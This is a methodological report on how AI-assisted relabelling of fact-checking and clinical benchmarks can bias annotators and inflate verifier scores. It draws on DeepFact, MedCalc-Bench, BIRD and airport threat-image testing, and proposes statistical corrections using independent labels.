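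Beck and colleagues suggest monitoring for annotators who accept or reject every AI suggestion, though they caution that this may not change the overall pattern. Acceptance rates are more useful when the organisers know how often the verifier is right in disputes. In DeepFact's first audit, it was right in 63% of disputes over known-answer items. If that rate held for one expert's disputes and the expert sided with the verifier in 95% of them, the verifier would have been wrong in at least 32% of the disputes and the expert would still have agreed with it. An expert who sided with the verifier in 63% of disputes might have done so only when it was right, or might have chosen at random.

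Experts can relabel the same items later with the AI hidden, which tests whether a change of label lasts. DeepFact did not do this. An expert who returns to the original label did not necessarily defer to the AI, because they may have checked the evidence properly and then failed to find the decisive passage again. The organisers should therefore compare how often experts reverse these changes with how often they abandon labels they chose without AI, and ask them why they changed their minds.

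### False threats in airport screening

Airports have long used planted test items in routine work. Threat image projection inserts a recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was a test. The system records each projected threat as found or missed. In the European Union, screeners who miss too many have to take more training.

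Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They first asked how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. Reliability is the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7 while the average detection rate was below 90%. As more screeners approached a perfect score, reaching 0.7 took 189 tests. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual, which took 214 tests on average.

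They also found that the Spearman–Brown formula predicted reliability well. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

kr ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r].

DeepFact provides little evidence about individual experts, because each probably faced only four or five wrong challenges on known-answer items. If annotators differ as much as the screeners did, five planted tests would have a reliability of only about 0.1. A team needs far fewer tests per person to estimate deference for the whole group than to rank its members.

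Buser and colleagues then checked whether the scores predicted how well screeners detected real objects. They used 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of the items. A screener whose detection rate on projected images was one standard deviation above average had nearly 50% higher odds of finding them, equivalent to a detection rate of about 85% instead of 79%. Benchmark teams could likewise test whether logs of the sources labellers opened predict their mistakes on planted verdicts.

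However, the screeners detected projected threats more often than real ones, perhaps because some of the images look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images and judged that 34% had visible flaws or unrealistic scenarios, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats in bags. Screeners may learn to look for these flaws instead of weapons. Experts could similarly learn to recognise planted rationales by their style, and would then look less deferential than they are.

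The airport's system also had no usable record of false alarms, so a screener who flagged too many bags could still get a high score. An audit that plants only wrong verdicts has the same weakness, since an expert could pass by rejecting every challenge. The planted verdicts must therefore appear alongside correct challenges.

Projected threats also make rare events more common, and people are better at finding things they see often. Planted wrong verdicts might likewise keep auditors alert when a verifier is nearly always right. But auditors who regularly see them may defer less than they would in an ordinary audit.

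### What to tell the experts, and what to release

DeepFact's experts knew that their work contained hidden tests and that the AI made mistakes. This would not have prepared them for verdicts that the organisers had deliberately made wrong. Participants in some medical studies are told even less. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, the researchers told three radiologists that marks on chest X-rays came from an AI, but had placed the marks by hand. The radiologists knew that a device was tracking their eyes, but not specifically why.

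A benchmark team can tell experts before they agree to take part that some verdicts will be deliberately wrong, without revealing which. Airport screeners know that the system tests them, and their scores still predict how well they find real threats. The warning will probably make experts more careful. According to the 2003 mammography study, readers who know they are being tested usually find more cancers but also raise more false alarms. Since the warning applies to every condition, the comparison is still fair, though the measured harm may be smaller than in an ordinary audit.

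The organisers should not cut experts' pay for believing a planted verdict, although DeepFact made full payment depend on hidden tests. It is unfair to penalise people for trusting something the organisers falsified, and a handful of planted verdicts can't reliably identify a poor annotator.

After labelling, the organisers should show each expert the planted verdicts, the correct answers and the evidence. Experts should also be able to revisit related claims, because a false statement about a trial could have affected their labels on other claims about the same trial. Choosing test items whose sources have no bearing on the rest of the benchmark reduces this risk.

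Planted items also need to stay out of the released benchmark. DeepFact's test set includes all 143 known-answer items, and the 120 sentences the team altered make up 19% of it. Once these items are public, developers can tune a verifier on them, so the team will need new, private ones to decide which verifiers may trigger an audit.

Planted verdicts could do more damage than altered sentences, because audit-then-score copies every accepted verdict and rationale into the benchmark. The organisers should run the experiment on a separate copy of the benchmark and discard the labels and rationales it produces. They can publish the error counts for each condition immediately and release the test items once they no longer need them.

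## How deferred labels change model scores

Audit-then-score evaluates a verifier against labels that the verifier has just helped to revise. When an expert accepts an incorrect verdict, the verifier gains a point for it. When there are only two possible answers, such as "supported" and "unsupported", we can calculate exactly how far off the verifier's score is.

### The error in a verifier's score

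A verifier earns a point whenever its verdict matches the final label. If the label is right, the verifier deserves whatever it gets. If the label is wrong, a wrong verdict must match it, because there is only one wrong answer to give, and the verifier gains a point it should not have. A right verdict contradicts the wrong label, and the verifier loses a point it should have had. So

measured score − true score = (shared errors + wrong adoptions − correct verdicts that the final labels reject) ÷ (all items).

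The table applies this to the 143 known-answer items in DeepFact's first audit, using the counts reconstructed earlier. The last two rows are hypothetical.

| Labels used for scoring | Wrong labels that match the AI | Wrong labels that contradict it | AI's score | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers | 0 | 0 | 72.7% | 0 |
| Experts' original labels | 16 | 40 | 55.9% | −16.8 |
| Experts' labels after the audit | 20 | 8 | 81.1% | +8.4 |
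| Every dispute settled correctly | 16 | 0 | 83.9% | +11.2 |
| Every challenge accepted | 39 | 0 | 100% | +27.3 |

The audit replaced a large underestimate of the model's score with a smaller overestimate. A reader who knows only that the labels got better would not expect the score to be too high.

The overestimate would have been larger if the experts had made every decision correctly. They refused eight valid corrections, so the AI missed eight points it should have received, which offset some of the points it shouldn't have. Because mistakes in opposite directions cancel, a score close to the truth is poor evidence that the labels are right. Under the formula, the error in the score can never exceed the share of wrong labels, which was 19.6% after the first audit.

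### Labels that nobody disputed

The AI got 16 undeserved points because the experts made the same errors, and four because they adopted its wrong answers. If the experts had resisted all four wrong challenges, its score would have fallen only from 81.1% to 78.3%. Correcting the 16 shared errors instead would have lowered it to 69.9%, slightly below its true accuracy. Checking some of the claims on which the expert and the AI agree is therefore at least as important as preventing deference.

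They agreed on 80 of the 143 items and were wrong on 16 of those, or one in five. At that rate, a random sample of 50 agreements would contain about ten errors, from which the organisers could estimate that between 11% and 33% of all agreements are wrong. Shared errors would then add between 6 and 18 points to the score. This estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to warn readers that the score is too high. The error rate among ordinary claims could be quite different, because most of the known-answer items contain planted errors.

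The reviewer should be someone new to the claim, because an expert who missed an error and then sees that the AI found none either has little reason to look again.

### Verifiers that never challenged the labels

A verifier that is not used in the audit can end up scoring lower than one that is, even if both are equally accurate. A hypothetical second verifier might also get 72.7% of the known-answer items right, but make mistakes unrelated to those of the experts and the first verifier. Against the original labels, the two would score nearly the same, at 55% and 56%. Against the audited labels, the first verifier scores 81%, and the second would score about 64%.

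The audit raised both scores because it improved the labels, but it also opened a 17-point gap between two verifiers of the same quality. Even if the experts had settled every dispute correctly, the gap would have narrowed only to 16 points, with scores of 84% and 68%, because the first verifier matches all 16 shared errors and the second would match only about four.

DeepFact's published results compare verifiers that had this advantage with others that did not. Huang and colleagues scored all of them against the labels as they stood after round 3:

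| Verifier | Underlying model | Challenged the labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-5 | Round 3 | 87.2% |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-4.1 | Round 2 | 83.4% |
| DeepFact-Eval | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | 81.5% |
| DeepFact-Eval | Qwen-3-32B | Never | 72.5% |
| GPT-Researcher | GPT-4.1 | Never | 69.1% |
| SmolAgents | GPT-4.1 | Round 1 | 68.8% |
| FIRE | GPT-4.1 | Never | 58.5% |
| SAFE | GPT-4.1 | Never | 55.9% |
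| FactCheck-GPT | GPT-4.1 | Never | 55.0% |
| VeriScore | GPT-4.1 | Never | 52.5% |

GPT-Researcher is a general research agent that the team adapted for checking claims. The last four are older fact-checkers, which split a sentence into small facts and mostly look for short passages that confirm them. These four do no better than a program that labels every claim "supported", which would score about 60%.

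### Why the other fact-checkers had no turn

Huang and colleagues say they ran no further audits because none of the competing verifiers beat DeepFact-Eval on the known-answer items. Skipping these audits saves expert time. The final labels were wrong on 13 of the 143 known-answer items. A verifier that is right 70% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the experts', would catch about nine of those 13 errors but would also dispute about 39 correct labels.

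However, some of those nine corrections might fix errors that DeepFact-Eval shares with the experts and so never disputes. A verifier that is worse overall can still be the only one to dispute a wrong label.

The entry test also favours verifiers that reject many claims, because 84% of the known-answer items are planted errors. GPT-Researcher's published error rates imply that it labelled about nine in ten claims as supported and caught about a fifth of the unsupported ones. If it caught planted errors at the same rate, it would get about a third of the known-answer items right. SAFE rejects far more claims and by the same calculation would get nearly three-quarters right, although it scores 13 points below GPT-Researcher on the full benchmark. On that estimate, SAFE would have scored higher than the experts' unaided labels, so it would have qualified as a challenger at the start.

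### How much of DeepFact-Eval's lead could be an artefact

With GPT-4.1, DeepFact-Eval leads GPT-Researcher by 14.3 points, or 89 of the 621 test claims. When two systems disagree on an item and its label changes, one gains a correct answer and the other loses one. *SALUS* (2026), an audit of benchmarks in which AI systems write database queries, therefore calculates that one correction can move the gap between two systems by up to two items. About 45 labels would have to be wrong in DeepFact-Eval's favour for corrections to erase its lead.

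If ordinary claims are mislabelled as often as the known-answer items, the test set contains about 56 wrong labels. Nearly all of them would have to favour DeepFact-Eval, which is unlikely. GPT-Researcher also runs on GPT-4.1 and passes most claims, so it probably gains from some of the wrong labels too, especially where an expert passed a faulty sentence.

The Qwen version's result is also reassuring. This version runs on another company's open model and never challenged a label, yet it still outscored GPT-Researcher. It uses the same search routine as the two versions that did challenge labels, so it may find the same papers and make some of the same mistakes, but its different underlying model should reduce that overlap.

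Smaller differences in the table are much less secure. The GPT-5 version leads the GPT-4.1 version by 24 claims, so 12 wrong labels could account for the whole lead, and GPT-5 was the last to challenge the labels. Six wrong labels could account for the GPT-4.1 version's lead over the Gemini version.

Huang and colleagues tested DeepFact-Eval's lead over GPT-Researcher by resampling the 15 reports, and got a 95% interval of 7.4 to 23.3 points. This interval accounts for the chance that the 15 reports were unusual, but not for labels biased toward one verifier, because every resample uses the same labels.

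Their other safeguards include numbered versions of the benchmark, which let researchers compare scores fairly over time but don't remove bias from any given version. The known-answer items show how many labels are wrong. They would also reveal inflation if the team published two scores for each verifier on those items, one against the known answers and one against the experts' labels. The expert re-audit begins only after AI-driven updates have changed about 5% of the labels. By the *SALUS* calculation, that many changes can move the gap between two verifiers by 10 points, so considerable bias could build up before the re-audit starts.

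Labels from other datasets are a stronger check, because DeepFact-Eval had no part in making them. Besides SciFact, the team tested it on Factcheck-Bench, a set of claims from language models' answers to general questions, where it matched 82.0% of the labels. These results suggest that DeepFact-Eval is a capable verifier, but the analysis includes no other verifiers, so it can't confirm the size of DeepFact-Eval's lead.

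Team members then reviewed the 36 disputes on Factcheck-Bench, attributed 32 of them to problems with the labels or claims, and raised the estimate to 93.0%. One claim was that China's Olympic success since the 1980s has been "remarkable", which is a matter of opinion. As with SciFact, they reviewed only the disputes, so any errors the verifier shares with the labels still count in its favour.

### The MedCalc-Bench audit

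Medical researchers have tried a form of auditing that leaves physicians less room to defer. MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can calculate a clinical score, such as one for stroke risk, from a patient's notes. GPT-4 extracted the relevant values from the notes and scripts calculated the answers, so the original labels were partly AI-generated.

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, checked the 1,047 test labels in three stages:

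1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro saw each label and how GPT-4 had arrived at it, and looked for mistakes. It ran five times per case, and the team flagged a label if at least four runs objected. This flagged 279 labels, or 26.6%.
2. In a separate process, Gemini calculated each answer from the notes alone, without seeing the original label. The team kept 887 answers on which most of the five runs agreed. Of these, 286 differed from the original by more than 5% or found that the notes did not allow an answer.
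3. Three physicians worked out 50 of the disputed cases themselves, each case going to one physician, mostly without seeing either label.

The physicians' answers agreed with the new label in 37 cases and with the original in 10. In one flagged case, GPT-4 had mistaken a patient's haemoglobin for albumin, which led to an impossible value. Because the physicians mostly did their own calculations, their agreement with Gemini is much better evidence for the new labels than an auditor's acceptance of Gemini's rationale would be.

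Four frontier models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels of the 887 cases, and 16 to 23 points higher against the new ones. Mistakes that Gemini shares with the models could explain some of this rise. Gemini agreed with 601 of the original labels, so these affect both scores almost equally. Physicians reviewed 50 of the other 286. If Gemini is wrong on 26% of the remaining 236, as it was in the physicians' sample, about 61 of the new labels are wrong, or 7% of the 887. Even if all of these favoured the models, they would explain about 7 points of the rise, which is less than half of it for each model.

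The limit is generous because these answers are numbers, so a model's wrong answer gains a point only if the label contains nearly the same mistake. When there are only two possible answers, a wrong verdict always matches a wrong label.

Each case had only one physician, so nobody could tell a physician's mistake from a wrong label. Many questions also have no single right answer, because the notes cover several weeks and the questions do not specify when to calculate the score. Gemini's five runs could all misapply a scoring rule in the same way. The first two stages gave similar error rates, but this is weak confirmation because both relied on the same model.

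Ye and colleagues also trained two copies of a small open model, one on the original labels and one on Gemini's. On the 50 cases that physicians had worked out, the copy trained on Gemini's labels got 51.9% right and the other got 38.4%. Wrong labels can therefore make a model worse as well as misstate its score. Training a verifier on deferred labels would likewise teach it the mistakes that experts had accepted, and scoring it against the same labels would count those mistakes as correct.

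Readers also need to know which labels a score refers to. Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model scored 54.4% on MedCalc-Bench, without stating the version. When Ye's team ran the model, it scored 62.6% on the original version and 80.5% on a later revision by the benchmark's developers. That revision replaced about 70% of the test items and annotations, so corrected labels alone do not explain the difference. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn’t Measure What You Think* (2026) ranks published results in one table but warns that they come from different versions and are not directly comparable.

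### When corrected labels change the ranking

Correcting wrong labels doesn't change the ranking of models if the errors lowered every model's score by the same amount. The ranking can change if the errors lowered some scores more than others, or raised the scores of models whose answers matched the wrong labels.

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found large changes in scores and rankings after errors were corrected in BIRD, a benchmark in which systems turn plain-language questions into database queries. An AI agent running on OpenAI's o3 model reported possible errors in 100 sampled items, and the researchers corrected 48 of them. They ran 16 systems on both the original and corrected versions, and systems moved five places on average. CHESS went from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while MAC-SQL rose from 14th to fifth.

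After the corrections, the average system gained credit for about 16 items previously marked wrong and lost credit for eight previously marked right. On some of those eight, the system had probably given the same wrong answer as the original label. It may have lost others because the researchers also rewrote 19 of the questions, which changed the task.

This procedure could lead the researchers to defer to the agent. They checked its objections against the database and outside references, but they also went through up to three rounds of revision to reach consensus with it, whereas DeepFact's experts could reject a challenge and move on. The sample of 100 is also small. A system that scores 75% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the exact rankings are unreliable.

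Corrections that anyone can check against a written rule avoid much of this risk. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) rescored saved answers from three models after fixing errors in benchmarks about applying policies. The instructions for one tax benchmark require a negative amount to be entered as zero, but the program that produced the reference answers skipped this step. Restoring the step changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. Google's Gemma 4 31B gained 25 correct answers and Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gained 15, so Haiku's lead over Gemma shrank from 14 answers to four. The ranking stayed the same, with OpenAI's GPT6 Luna first.

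In another tax benchmark, the labels were fine but the scoring program deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million. After Xiao and Cai fixed this and an error in how the program handled zero, the number of accepted answers per model rose from eight or nine out of 96 to between 87 and 91. GPT6 Luna fell from first place to last, though the models' scores are so close that another run could reorder them.

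Rankings can also be fairly stable. *Hard or Mislabeled?* corrected labels on a set of difficult images, which raised the best model's score from 62.5% to 70.5%, but the rankings of 103 models before and after correction had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical. Much of the increase arose because this scoring accepted the corrected answer as well as the original, so scores could only go up. Under stricter scoring, which also withdrew credit for wrong original labels, the best model gained just 1.0 point on the images covered, which could be chance.

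On a second set of images, the AI judges missed almost all the label errors that a human annotator found, so the judges' corrections barely changed the scores. A small change in scores after an AI audit may mean that the auditor made the same mistakes that are in the labels.

A hidden test set does not solve the problem either if the same process produced its labels. *SALUS* compared BIRD's public and hidden rankings and found that they agreed even on pairs of systems too close to separate reliably. One explanation is that both sets contain the same kinds of label error, so the same systems gain from matching those errors on both. *SALUS* also considers other causes.

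There is less evidence on whether relabelling favours models from the auditor's own family. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 scored much higher when the labels came from people who had seen its suggestions. But Song and colleagues found no significant change in their main comparison when they replaced GPT-5.5's labels with human ones. The results may differ because Schroeder's annotators saw the AI's answers and Song's did not. Benchmark makers could test for favouritism by comparing the score gains of models from the auditor's family with those of other models of similar accuracy.

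### Estimating a score from independent labels

A benchmark team could also leave the labels alone and estimate a model's accuracy from a small random sample that people check without seeing any AI verdict. For a model with accuracy θ, a sample of n answers gives a standard error of

√[θ(1 − θ) ÷ n].

With 200 checked answers from a model that is right 80% of the time, the standard error is 2.8 points.

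The sample must cover all kinds of answers. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) divided models' answers into groups by the model's confidence, sampled at random from each group, and weighted the results by group size. This works even when the confidence ratings are very inaccurate, because they only determine the groups. Sampling in proportion to group size cut the typical error for GPT-5.5 to about 2.5 points with 200 labels. Taking equal numbers from each group raised it to 4.6, because it used up labels on very small groups. Audit-then-score reviews only disputed claims, but an audit team could use the same method with disputed and undisputed claims as the two groups.

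Another way to save human effort is to have an AI judge mark every answer, and use human labels only to measure how often the judge is wrong. Suppose the judge accepts a share s of right answers and a share α of wrong ones. Its overall acceptance rate is

q = sθ + α(1 − θ), which gives θ = (q − α) ÷ (s − α).

For example, a judge that accepts 95% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones accepts 86% of the answers from a model that is 80% accurate. Applying the formula to that 86% gives the model's true accuracy, (0.86 − 0.50) ÷ (0.95 − 0.50) = 80%.

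People must estimate s and α from a limited number of labels, and the correction more than doubles the effect of any error in those estimates because it divides by 0.45. By Choi and colleagues' formula, using this judge would take 2.3 times as many human labels as a simple random sample to reach the same precision, even though 86% of its judgements are right. It would save labels only if it accepted fewer than about 29% of the wrong answers.

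A judge's accuracy can be misleading because most answers from a good model are right. A judge that accepts every answer is 80% accurate on a model that is 80% accurate, but it provides no information about the model. The measure that matters is the difference between s and α, which shows how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones.

Choi's team tested this by having eight models judge one another's answers, which gave 56 pairs. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, only six pairs reduced the number of human labels needed. On MMMU-Pro, where the questions include images, none did. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as a random sample. GPT-5.5 is right on about 80.5% of these questions, so marking every answer correct would have been nearly as accurate. The largest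 reduction in labels, about 31%, came from GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

Real savings would be smaller. The comparison ignores the work of finding enough wrong answers to estimate α. To find 50 wrong answers from a model with 80% accuracy, a team would have to check about 250. Running the judge also costs money. In the six favourable cases, using it saved money only if a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55 depending on the pair. An unaided DeepFact label costs up to $12.50, and at that price five of the six would save money, though checking a research claim also costs far more than judging a multiple-choice answer.

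DeepFact's problem is harder because its unaided experts were often wrong. The same formula can correct for this if the experts' mistakes are unrelated to the verifier's. An expert who is right 60.8% of the time will then agree with 60.8% of right verdicts and 39.2% of wrong ones. The first verifier matched 55.9% of the original labels on the known-answer items, which gives an estimated accuracy of 77%, not far from the true 72.7%. But because the experts were so often wrong, the correction divides by only 0.22, and with 143 items the margin of error is about 38 points either way.

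Only 23 of the known-answer items are true sentences, whereas most ordinary claims are true. If a team weighted a verifier's results to match the usual mix of true and false claims, the score would depend heavily on those 23 items and have a margin of error of roughly ten points.

A better plan would be to label a small random sample of ordinary claims very carefully, for instance by giving experts more time and the AI's sources but not its verdicts. The team could measure how much the audited labels raise or lower a verifier's score on this sample, then correct its score on the full dataset by that amount. If 9% of the audited labels are wrong, 200 careful labels would give a standard error of about 2.1 points. Scoring a verifier with 85% accuracy on the sample alone would require about 280 careful labels for the same precision. At 25 minutes each, 200 labels would take 83 hours and cost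 about $2,500. The team could reuse them to correct the score of any verifier, including those that never had a chance to challenge the audited labels.
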